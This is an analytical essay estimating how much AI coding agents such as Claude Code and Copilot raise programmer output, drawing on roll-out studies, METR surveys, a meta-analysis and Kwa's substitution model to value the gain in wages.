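In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied programmers at Microsoft, where they work. They followed programmers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026 and counted their merged pull requests until 29 April. To project what these adopters would have merged without the agents, they used the average output of each of ten groups of programmers who had never used either tool, and how those averages had tracked the adopters' output over the previous 15 months.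 Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than projected, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

A test of the method using a false roll-out date, October 2025, estimated an effect of −1.1%, with an interval comfortably around zero, as a sound method should. The gain after the real roll-out lasted, at 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, and the difference between the two figures is within the noise.

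However, programmers chose whether to adopt an agent, and those who tried one in its first week were probably keener than average. The fake roll-out would detect a group that was already speeding up, but not people who adopted an agent because a big project was starting that week. On the other hand, Microsoft's programmers had used Copilot in their code editors for years, so the 24% is mostly a gain on top of older AI tools, and the gain over no AI at all should be larger.

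In a second analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each programmer's weeks with one another. People merged 15.0% more in weeks with three days of agent use than in their own weeks without any, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more days. This comparison removes differences between people but not between weeks, since a programmer with many easy fixes to do may both use the agent more and merge more. In the same data, Copilot CLI users gained 24.9% in weeks when they used it and Claude Code users 11.4%, although programmers outside Microsoft generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work, which suggests that the mix of tasks can matter a lot.

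Busy weeks can also distort the comparison, so *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) holds coding time constant. Over 43 weeks, 16,223 Microsoft engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same measured effort. That is a time saving of 29% per pull request, but it applies only to the heaviest weeks and shouldn't be used as an average.

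The longest record comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

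How much of the doubling AI caused depends on what one assumes about the colleagues in the comparison. With no allowance for changes that affected everyone, the whole doubling would count as AI's effect. In their preferred calculation, He and colleagues compare developers only within the same month, which removes the effect of anything that raised everybody's output, such as a company-wide push. They estimate that starting to use AI, and then using it as much as people did by April 2026, raises output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods, which use only people who had not yet started as the comparison, give increases of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

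The methods give different results mainly for early 2026, when output rose steeply across the company. By then almost everyone used AI, and after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 only 36 developers in the data worked without it. With so few developers for comparison, the strict methods attribute most of the rise to the time period rather than to AI. He and colleagues argue that this understates an effect that grows with use, and that seems right. But their preferred method can't fully separate AI's effect on output from the tendency of productive people to use AI more.

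They also checked whether the developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output gains should be measured over the same working time. Removing a full fifth lowers the output multiplier from 1.46 to about 1.36, and the time saving from 32% to 26%.

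Gains varied widely with AI use. Developers in the top quarter for AI use roughly tripled their output by the ninth month, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be partly a result of high output, so other developers might not triple theirs by using AI more. AI raised output by 44% in code started since 2022, but by only 12% in older code, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. METR also found its slowdown in mature projects, so the age of a company's code may matter as much as which agent it buys. He and colleagues consider their company an unusually favourable case and their results an upper bound for the industry at that time.

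Gains measured in public code are larger. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, between 2022 and 2026. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. Code completion raised commits (saved changes to a program) by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

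The 180% rise in commits would equal a 64% time saving if every commit took the same amount of work, but commits vary, and the result depends heavily on the unit of output. Agents working alongside a programmer raised lines of code by 741% but pull requests by only 65%, and finished releases rose less still. Developers who had been less active gained most, so the average also includes many people who may not program full-time. The pull-request figure, equivalent to a 39% time saving, is closer to the measures companies use.

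Demirer and colleagues also cite studies by Sarkar and by Chen et al. that found coding agents raised output by 35% to 40%, which is equivalent to cutting the time per unit of output by 26% to 29%. Some other gains faded. An earlier study by He and colleagues of Cursor in open-source projects found that an increase in output had vanished by the third month. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same kind of staggered comparison on projects that adopted agents, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues list it among the studies in which a large early gain faded. Murphy-Hill's team suggests that Microsoft's gain lasted because the tools were newer, and because an average over a whole project falls as less enthusiastic members start using the tools. Both explanations are plausible, but four months is a short time for ruling out fading.

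### Logs and memories

When agents do most of the typing, their transcripts record the work almost completely. Amy Deng of METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of her colleagues produced in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each one and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Deng measured the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. She divided the estimated time by the actual time and got savings factors from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person. The top of the published range, a 92% time saving, comes from the factor of 13.

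Deng treats these factors as a soft upper limit. When she checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates, the model's were usually higher, and the two typically differed by a factor of two or three. The transcripts also include extra jobs, or "Cadillac tasks", which in one check made up about 47% of the time the model estimated an unaided person would have needed. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, and extra tasks done in parallel may well be the less important ones.

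Even a correct speedup factor applies only to the hours worked with AI. Deng gives the example of someone who spends four hours with Claude Code at a factor of four and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's output would have taken 20 hours, so the gain is 2.5 times. The wage formula should instead use the time saved on the old mix of work. For a day with four hours of coding and four of meetings, AI cuts eight hours to five, a saving of 37.5%.

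Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to finished code instead of transcripts. It had three AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would have taken to complete each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier.

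The start of that series is unreliable, because it rests on only 101 working days of data and the share fell to 0.7% in the next quarter. The share has clearly risen since then, but it counts only exceptional days, so it doesn't measure how much an ordinary day improved. The three models' estimates also differed, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for the typical pull request. Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built something else.

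Simple counts of code are a worse measure. Li and colleagues found that merged pull requests in vLLM, an open-source program for running AI models, grew from 38 a month in 2023 to 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. But the project was also gaining about ten contributors a month, and there was no comparison group, so the 21-fold growth tells us almost nothing about how AI affected any one contributor's output.

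Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic models this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion, which assumes that a line of code was as good and as concise as before. The public GitHub data give reason to doubt that assumption, because agents also raised lines of code about eightfold there, while pull requests rose by only 65%.

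People's own estimates fall between the measured gains and the extreme ones. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. They reported a median speedup of 3 times on their tasks. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Cadillac tasks could explain the gap between speed and value. Only the value figures can be used in the wage formula, and they correspond to time savings of 29% to 50%.

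METR gives several reasons to doubt even those. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may like AI more than the rest. METR's own staff, who know how wrong people were in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked for evidence from seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, which falls within the months when METR's trial found a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants did different work, so both results could be right, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the gain of 2 times that respondents reported for March 2026 when asked the same question.

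### Pooling the studies

Another approach is to average everything. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, searched more than 10,000 records and kept 23 studies. Only 14 of these measured productivity, and the rest mostly concerned what students learn. The 14 came out in 2022–2025, and GitHub Copilot was the most common tool. Some recorded the time taken on a task and others the number of commits or lines of code, so the researchers needed a common scale. They used Hedges' g:

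g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average, pooled over both groups. J, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants, corrects for small samples by slightly shrinking the result. For completion times the sign is flipped, so a positive g always means AI helped. The pooled result was g = 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58, which means the average result with AI was about a third of a standard deviation better.

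A g of 0.33 can't be used directly in a wage calculation, because a third of a standard deviation is a different amount of time in every study. Suppose a task takes ten hours on average. If the standard deviation is two hours, a g of 0.33 is a saving of 40 minutes, or 7%. If it is eight hours, the saving is two hours and 38 minutes, or 26%. For a programmer who costs $75 an hour, that is $50 or $198 per task. Converting g to dollars therefore requires the average and standard deviation of task times from the original studies, and studies that counted commits or lines of code have no task times to use.

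Laboratory studies had an average g of 0.73, compared with 0.19 for studies in companies and 0.01 for studies of open-source projects. Neither of the last two averages differed significantly from zero. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08, against 0.50 for the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Based on the variation the researchers report, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3.

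Maier and colleagues also found that the pooled figure stayed stable as they added newer studies, and suggested that better models may not be driving the gains. That suggestion goes too far, because their studies end in 2025, few of them tested agents, and most of the roll-out gains came later. Still, the analysis gives good reason to distrust any forecast that starts from laboratory exercises.

### Three estimates for late 2026

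Converted to time savings, the main results look like this. A minus sign means that work took longer with AI.

| Study | Tools | Design | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot completion, by 2023 | Trial, one set task | 56% |
| Cui et al. | Copilot | Trials at three companies | 21% |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor, early 2025 | Trial, own tasks | −19% (−39% to −2%) |
| METR, returning programmers | Agents, late 2025 | Trial, own tasks | 18% (−9% to 38%) |
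| METR, new programmers | Agents, late 2025 | Trial, own tasks | 4% (−9% to 15%) |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Roll-out | 19% (13% to 25%) |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, to April 2026 | Roll-out | 12% to 32%, by method |
| METR survey | Any AI, early 2026 | Self-reported value | 29% to 50% |

The newest roll-out data end in April 2026, seven months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, so a figure for the end of the year requires some extrapolation. The three estimates below are average time savings over the whole working week of a programmer who uses AI. The wage formula accounts for non-users separately, through the share of people who use AI.

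**The low estimate is 10%, or 11% more output.** This is METR's late-2025 average of 6% with a small correction for missing tasks. It is also a little below the strictest estimate from He and colleagues and the bottom of the interval at Microsoft. The true figure could be lower, but believing that requires taking METR's results at face value, which METR doesn't, and assuming that a year of better agents added nothing.

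**The middle estimate is 20%, or 25% more output.** Its main support is the 19% at Microsoft, which comes from many people using agents daily. That figure is too low because it leaves out whatever the older Copilot tools had already saved. It is also too high for the average user because it covers early adopters and counts pull requests of unknown value. Nobody has measured either error well enough to correct for it, so the middle estimate is based on the assumption that they roughly cancel. The 21% from Cui et al. is close, but it shouldn't count as confirmation because it comes from much weaker tools.

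**The high estimate is 50%, or twice the output.** It is based on the raw doubling at the company that He and colleagues studied, Kwa's inference about Anthropic, and the top of the range in METR's survey. All three are known to be biased upward. He and colleagues prefer a figure of 32%, and they consider the company a best case. For the average to be 50%, ordinary programmers would have to be gaining more in late 2026 than that company's programmers did in April. That could happen if they came to use agents as heavily as the company's top quarter, whose output tripled.

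The middle estimate is the best one to use, but the true figure is more likely to be above it than below, because models have improved since April and the light users who gained nothing have had more time to become regular users. All three estimates count merged pull requests or completed tasks as output, and much of that gain may not reach finished software, judging by Demirer and colleagues' figures for releases.

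## Work out how much of the speed-up reaches finished software

A merged pull request or a completed task is not yet software that a customer can use. Somebody has to decide what to build before the coding starts, and afterwards somebody has to review, test and release the change and fix whatever it breaks. Large gains at one stage may not carry through to the others. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, published by Faros AI, which sells software that tracks engineering teams, reports that AI assistants were associated with 98% more merged pull requests but only 21% more completed tasks, while companies' delivery of software stayed flat.

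Suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 28 hours on everything else. If AI triples coding speed, the 12 hours shrink to four and the same work takes 32 hours, so output per week rises to 1.25 times its old level. Even if coding took no time, the other 28 hours would limit output to 1.43 times its old level. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

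Amdahl's law assumes that software needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Real teams have some choice. A programmer might build three rough versions of a feature instead of holding a long meeting about which one to build, so that extra code replaces some of the other work. In his July 2026 note for METR, Kwa gives a formula that covers both cases:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is total output as a multiple of its level before AI, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Here g is the coding speed-up as a multiple, so tripling the speed gives g = 3. In the earlier conversion from time savings, g was a percentage gain. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily coding can replace other work. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding, and that people divide their time in the most productive way both before and after they get AI.

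At σ = 0 coding can't replace anything else, and the formula reduces to U = 1/(β/g + 1 − β), which is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the exponent 1/(σ − 1) divides by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches g^β. At σ = 2 it is a plain weighted average, βg + (1 − β). For a programmer who used to spend 30% of the week coding and now codes three times as fast, the results are:

| σ | Share of the week spent coding with AI | Code output | Total output |
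|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 1 | 30% | 3 times | 1.39 times |
| 2 | 56% | 5.6 times | 1.6 times |

With easy substitution, the programmer writes more than five times as much code and produces 60% more in total.

The 30% is realistic. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog post updated in October 2026, cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that put writing and testing code at 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. The post also cites Software.com's monitoring of 250,000 developers, in which the median developer coded for 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of the week. The 11% is probably too low to use for β, because Software.com was probably measuring little more than time in a code editor, and agents also help people read unfamiliar code and find bugs. With β at 11%, Amdahl's law would also cap the gain at 12%, half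 of what Microsoft's programmers gained in merged pull requests after adopting agents.

### From eight times the code to about twice the research

Kwa used the formula to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor meant for its researchers' output. He could observe the rise in code output, M, but not the coding speed-up, g. The two can differ because people change how long they spend coding, and his model relates them as M = g^σ / U^(σ−1), where U is the rise in researchers' output. He set β at 0.5, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. If σ is 1, researchers still spend half their time coding, so the speed-up is also eightfold and U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

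| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding now | Researchers' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have cut their coding time, so producing eight times the code took an enormous speed-up, which also freed many hours for the rest of their research. If code is a good substitute, they will have moved nearly all their time into coding, so a modest speed-up was enough. The offset is almost exact when code output rises by a factor of e², about 7.4. Kwa's estimate is stable because Anthropic's figure, 8, happens to be close to that.

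He also concludes that fixed proportions can't describe Anthropic. If coding took half the time and σ were 0, code output could at most double, however fast the agents were. Even a σ of 0.3 would require a 114-fold speed-up. But this argument holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If much of the new code is padding, fixed proportions could still hold for the code that matters.

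METR has a little evidence about padding from its early-2025 trial, in which ten programmers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. He also allows for AI speeding up throwaway code more than high-stakes code. That adjustment alone lowers the estimate of researchers' output from 2.83 times to between 2.33 and 2.66 times. Removing the padding as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08 times.

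Kwa settles on a speed-up of about 2.5 times. He doubts that padding explains much of the rise in code output, because output jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level in a single quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code. Any speed-up outside coding would raise his estimate, to 3.22 times if the other work went 1.3 times as fast. Code that nobody needed would lower it. His examples from METR include a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks, and he doesn't know how much of Anthropic's code is like that. A figure nearer 2 seems safer until Anthropic publishes a better measure than line counts.

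A lab's progress rises by less than its researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress grows with labour productivity raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who produce 2.83 times as much speed up the lab's progress by a factor of 1.77. Writing eight times as much code would therefore less than double the lab's progress, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace.

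### What smaller rises are worth

For ordinary companies σ matters a great deal, because their code output has risen much less than Anthropic's. If pull requests measure code in the way Anthropic's line counts do, and coding was half the work, Kwa's equations turn the low, middle and high estimates for late 2026 into these gains in total output:

| Estimate | More pull requests | Total gain, σ = 0 | Total gain, σ = 1 | Total gain, σ = 2 |
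|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Middle | 25% | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| High | 100% | 100% | 41% | 31% |

With σ at 0, the whole gain reaches finished software, because nobody can merge more code without also specifying, reviewing and releasing more. This 100% is a theoretical limit, since coding would have to take no time. With σ at 1, programmers merge more code while doing the same amount of other work. With σ at 2, they do less of the other work, which cancels some of the gain.

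Faros AI's figures provide a rough check. If 98% more pull requests produced 21% more completed tasks and σ is 1, coding must have been about 28% of the work, which is inside Bain's range. The match could be luck, since teams that use a lot of AI differ from other teams in other ways. But it is a reason to doubt that the full gain in coding reaches finished software.

A merged pull request has already passed some testing and review, so it covers more of the work than Bain's 30%. Counting about half of the measured gain is a reasonable compromise. On that basis, 25% more pull requests means about 12% more finished software, or the same amount of software in 11% less time.

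### Review queues, rework and defects

Google's DORA research programme studies how well companies deliver software. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) divides its measures into throughput (how much change a team delivers and how quickly) and instability (how often those changes go wrong). In 2024, according to the blog post that cites Bain, DORA found that a 25-percentage-point increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) instead associates AI adoption with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

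The 2025 findings come from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, so they show correlations but not causes. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. If that is right, an average gain is a poor guide to what a buyer should expect.

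Productivity dips for one to three months after a company adopts AI and then climbs, according to *DOP 365* (2026), a DevOps Paradox podcast episode about the 2026 report on returns.

The 2026 figures on instability are inconsistent. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the same report, lists a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents, and an increase from 5% to 6% in the change failure rate (the share of releases that cause a problem) in DORA's model. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. But the post also links AI to more completed work per team, so the two incident figures probably describe different groups of teams.

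Which figure is closer to the truth matters a lot. Suppose a team merged 100 changes a month before AI and now merges 125, and each failure takes three further changes to repair. At a 5% failure rate, 15 of the original 100 changes were repairs and 85 were useful. At 6%, 22.5 of the 125 are repairs and 102.5 are useful, so useful output has risen by 21% instead of 25%. If the failure rate had risen by 242%, to about 17%, 64 of the 125 changes would be repairs and 61 would be useful, fewer than the 85 before AI.

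Roll-out studies can't rule out that second case, because they count repairs as output. More recent data suggest it is unlikely to be the average case. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software companies, analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026. According to Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), success rates on the main branch (the shared version of a program that teams release from) had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken main branches sooner.

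Most of those teams still weren't shipping faster, because people were starting more work than they could review and merge. Since the first quarter, the number of active runs on feature branches, where programmers develop changes before merging them, had risen by 40% on a typical day. CircleCI sells tools for testing and merging code, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But JetBrains, which makes editors for programmers, also found that AI-generated changes were creating review bottlenecks, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

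Public projects have review queues too. Li and colleagues timed pull requests in vLLM and in SGLang, another open-source program for running AI models. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median pull request took 1.04 days to merge in vLLM and 0.62 days in SGLang, compared with 0.85 and 0.37 days over each project's whole history. The slowest tenth took more than two weeks. Comments per pull request in vLLM rose from 0.87 to 3.63, and bots accounted for only a small part of the increase.

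Only the hours people spend reviewing and correcting changes affect the wage calculation, though, not the time a change spends waiting. Those hours may fall on people that studies of programmers leave out. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which makes project-management software, in which engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

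The same survey found that the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week had fallen from 68% to 26% in a year. Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week, so most developers now report a saving below 25%. The drop is odd because the tools improved over that year. Developers may have become better at estimating their savings, or the time they saved writing code may have gone into checking it. The two surveys may also have reached different people.

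Some defects don't appear until much later. The blog post that cites Bain also quotes Black Duck, a software security company, which found that the average program it examined had 581 known vulnerabilities in 2026, up from 280 a year earlier. Not all of that rise comes from AI-written code, because the number of known vulnerabilities also rises when people get better at finding them, and AI helps with that too.

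### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's experience suggests that having AI write most of the code isn't enough to speed up finished work. AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

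The news site Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Neither report contradicts the 75% figure. Typing was never most of the work, and a programmer who has to direct and check a change may spend nearly as long on it as before.

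The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since been more optimistic. In late November he said on a company podcast that the lab was still some way from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, although agents already planned and evaluated some experiments (Schock, 2026, in *Deepmind*). Four days after Schock's article appeared, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that he had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

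Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term for both AI that helps researchers at many steps, which could be a major factor now, and a loop that runs without researchers, which is still a long way off. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

His later statement is harder to reconcile with the October report, because the recent gains include Argon, the model the report assessed. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November doesn't necessarily show faster research, since several versions of one model could have been ready at about the same time. Incentives could also bias both sources, because a lab chief benefits from appearing to make fast progress and a safety report that found rapid acceleration would bring calls for tighter safeguards. The October report deserves more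 weight because it set out to assess the speed of research from end to end, and "a major factor" could describe a gain of almost any size.

### Counting code and counting software

Not all of the growth in code can be credited to AI, though people who think the gains are large often point to it. According to Li and colleagues, SGLang merged 42 pull requests a month in its first few months, 743 a month between January 2025 and June 2026, and 1,413 in June 2026 alone. Accounts registered as bots wrote almost none of these pull requests. As in vLLM, part of the growth came from new people, who made up about 40% of contributors in a typical month. The researchers also couldn't tell which changes AI had written.

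The increase is smaller for measures closer to the user. In Demirer and colleagues' data, lines of code rose far more than pull requests, and releases rose least. An agent can write 300 lines where a careful programmer would write 100, and the longer version is often worse because there is more code to maintain. A programmer who deletes 1,000 redundant lines has improved the program but hasn't raised the count of lines added.

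New projects and app releases are better measures than lines of code, but they have a similar weakness. A team can split one release into three. Agents also make it easy to publish an app that nobody installs, and that app counts as much as one with a million users. A rise in releases would be good evidence that programmers are finishing more software, but weak evidence that anyone wants it.

Volume is most informative when the job is fixed in advance. Google says that agents and developers together completed a complex code migration (moving existing code to a new system) six times faster than they could have a year earlier. A migration has a clear end point and needs few decisions about what to build, so β is high and most of the coding speed-up reaches the finished software. Google presumably chose a flattering example, but it shows why one company can report both a sixfold gain on a project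 and no significant acceleration overall.

### When agents review and test

The main counterargument is that humans no longer have to do the review and testing. β in Kwa's formula is the share of the work that AI speeds up, so it rises if agents take on more of the work. If β doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while the speed-up stays at three times, total output rises to 1.67 times its level without AI, instead of 1.25 times, if σ is 0. It rises to 1.93 times instead of 1.39 if σ is 1, and to 2.2 times instead of 1.6 if σ is 2.

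Some evidence supports the reply. The most detailed example comes from the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco, where one engineer did a job planned for four people. In August and September 2025, the engineer built a digital signature service using four AI agents, which covered requirements, specifications, coding and tests (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026, *One Developer Is All You Need*). The project took three sprints (three-week blocks of work) instead of the planned six. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-generated code without structural changes, and testers found one defect after validation.

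One engineer took three sprints to do work planned for four people over six sprints, which is an eighth of the planned labour. This saving is much larger than β = 0.6 and a threefold speed-up would produce. However, the comparison is with a plan and the team's past record, and nobody built the same service without AI. Three of the study's five authors work at the bank, and the engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's systems. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that the agents multiplied this expertise and could not have replaced it.

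Other signs are weaker. Cursor's chief executive said that reviewing code looked much as it had three years earlier, and the company bought Graphite, a start-up that makes review tools. *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*, an October 2026 paper from Develocity, which sells build and test software, still describes verification and review as the bottleneck for most teams. Hans Dockter, who wrote it, expects the bottleneck to move to deciding what to build once agents and better tools let review keep pace with coding.

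Agents are also unlikely to speed up every kind of work equally. Suppose coding takes 30% of the week and goes three times as fast, while review and testing take another 30% and go only one and a half times as fast, because a person still checks what the agents approve. If each unit of output needs the same mix of work as before, output rises to 1.43 times its old level, compared with 1.67 times if review and testing also went three times as fast. Even if agents made both kinds of work instantaneous, the remaining 40% of the week would cap output at 2.5 times its old level.

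The reply is right that the discount on measured gains should shrink as agents improve. If σ is 1 and pull requests rise by 25%, raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the gain in finished software from 12% to 17%. But some delays have little to do with how fast anyone works. At Itaú, the time from starting a piece of work to delivering it stayed between 15 and 20 days throughout the project, even as the engineer's output rose, because each piece had to wait for accessibility sign-offs, final checks and handovers to other teams.

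## Put a dollar value on the coding gain and compare it with what buyers pay

If 25% more pull requests turn into about 12% more finished software, a programmer with AI does the same work in 11% less time. The value of that time depends on how many programmers there are and what they cost, and the available counts of programmers differ considerably.

### The programmers' wage bill

In May 2025 American employers had 1,687,890 software developers on their payrolls and paid them an average of $148,100 a year, according to officeblues, a site that republishes federal occupation data. That comes to about $250 billion a year in wages.

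That is too low for this purpose because the survey behind it leaves out the self-employed and doesn't count overtime, some bonuses or the cost of benefits as wages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Assuming that benefits, payroll taxes and missing bonuses add about 35%, a developer costs roughly $200,000 a year and the American total is about $340 billion.

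Data USA counts 2,019,249 software developers in 2024, a fifth more than employers reported. Its figure comes from a Census Bureau household survey, which includes the self-employed and lets people describe their own jobs. At $200,000 per developer, the higher count would bring the total cost to $404 billion.

Daniotti et al.'s figure of $637 billion to $1,063 billion is higher still, because it includes coding by scientists, analysts and engineers. The narrower count is the better starting point here, since most studies of time savings covered professional developers. The broader figure matters later, because scientists and analysts buy AI tools too.

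World figures are much less certain. Appenzeller and Li cite developer counts as high as 47 million, but the higher counts generally include students, hobbyists and people who code only occasionally. Pay varies even more. An American developer's wage is only about one and a half times the $100,000 average that Appenzeller and Li use, and most of the world's programmers live in countries where pay is far lower.

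One way to avoid the head count is to assume that the world spends the same share of its income on programmers as the United States does. The US produces about 27% of world output (roughly $32.5 trillion out of $120 trillion), so the $340 billion spent on programmers there implies about $1.25 trillion worldwide. That is $42,000 each for 30 million programmers, benefits included, which seems about right for a workforce with so many people in India, China and Eastern Europe. With 47 million programmers, the total would stay the same and the average would drop to $27,000.

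The assumption could be wrong in either direction. America has most of the largest software companies, so its share may be unusually high. But those companies also employ many programmers abroad, whose pay the American figure excludes. The estimates below use $1.25 trillion.

### What the saving is worth

Companies that can produce software more cheaply spend less on what they would have built anyway, and they also commission software that used to cost too much. A simple formula covers both gains:

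value created = s·W + ½·ε·s²·W

W is the wage bill and s is the time saving. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity of software bought rises when its price falls by 1%. The formula assumes that cost falls in proportion to the labour saved and that demand follows a straight line.

Suppose a firm pays for 100 new features a year at $10,000 each. AI cuts the labour by 20%, so a feature now costs $8,000 and the firm saves $200,000 on the 100 it would have bought anyway. If ε is 1, the 20% fall in cost leads it to order 20 more. The firm wouldn't buy those 20 at $10,000 but does at $8,000, so each is worth between $8,000 and $10,000 to it. If demand follows a straight line between those prices, they are worth $9,000 on average, a gain of $1,000 each and $20,000 in total. The firm's total gain is $220,000, or 22% of its original $1 million bill.

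The table applies this to all programmers, with ε set to 1. The "finished software" rows use the discounted savings, which treat coding as half of the work. The "all measured output" rows assume each extra pull request is worth as much as the old ones cost.

| Estimate | Time saving | US, existing software | US, extra software | US total | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, finished software | 5% | $17bn | $0.4bn | $17bn | $64bn |
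| Middle, finished software | 11% | $37bn | $2bn | $39bn | $145bn |
| High, finished software | 29% | $99bn | $14bn | $113bn | $415bn |
| Low, all measured output | 10% | $34bn | $2bn | $36bn | $131bn |
| Middle, all measured output | 20% | $68bn | $7bn | $75bn | $275bn |
| High, all measured output | 50% | $170bn | $43bn | $213bn | $781bn |

The best single estimate is the middle one for finished software, $39 billion a year in the US and $145 billion worldwide. Those figures assume every programmer uses AI. If 80% do, they fall to about $32 billion and $116 billion.

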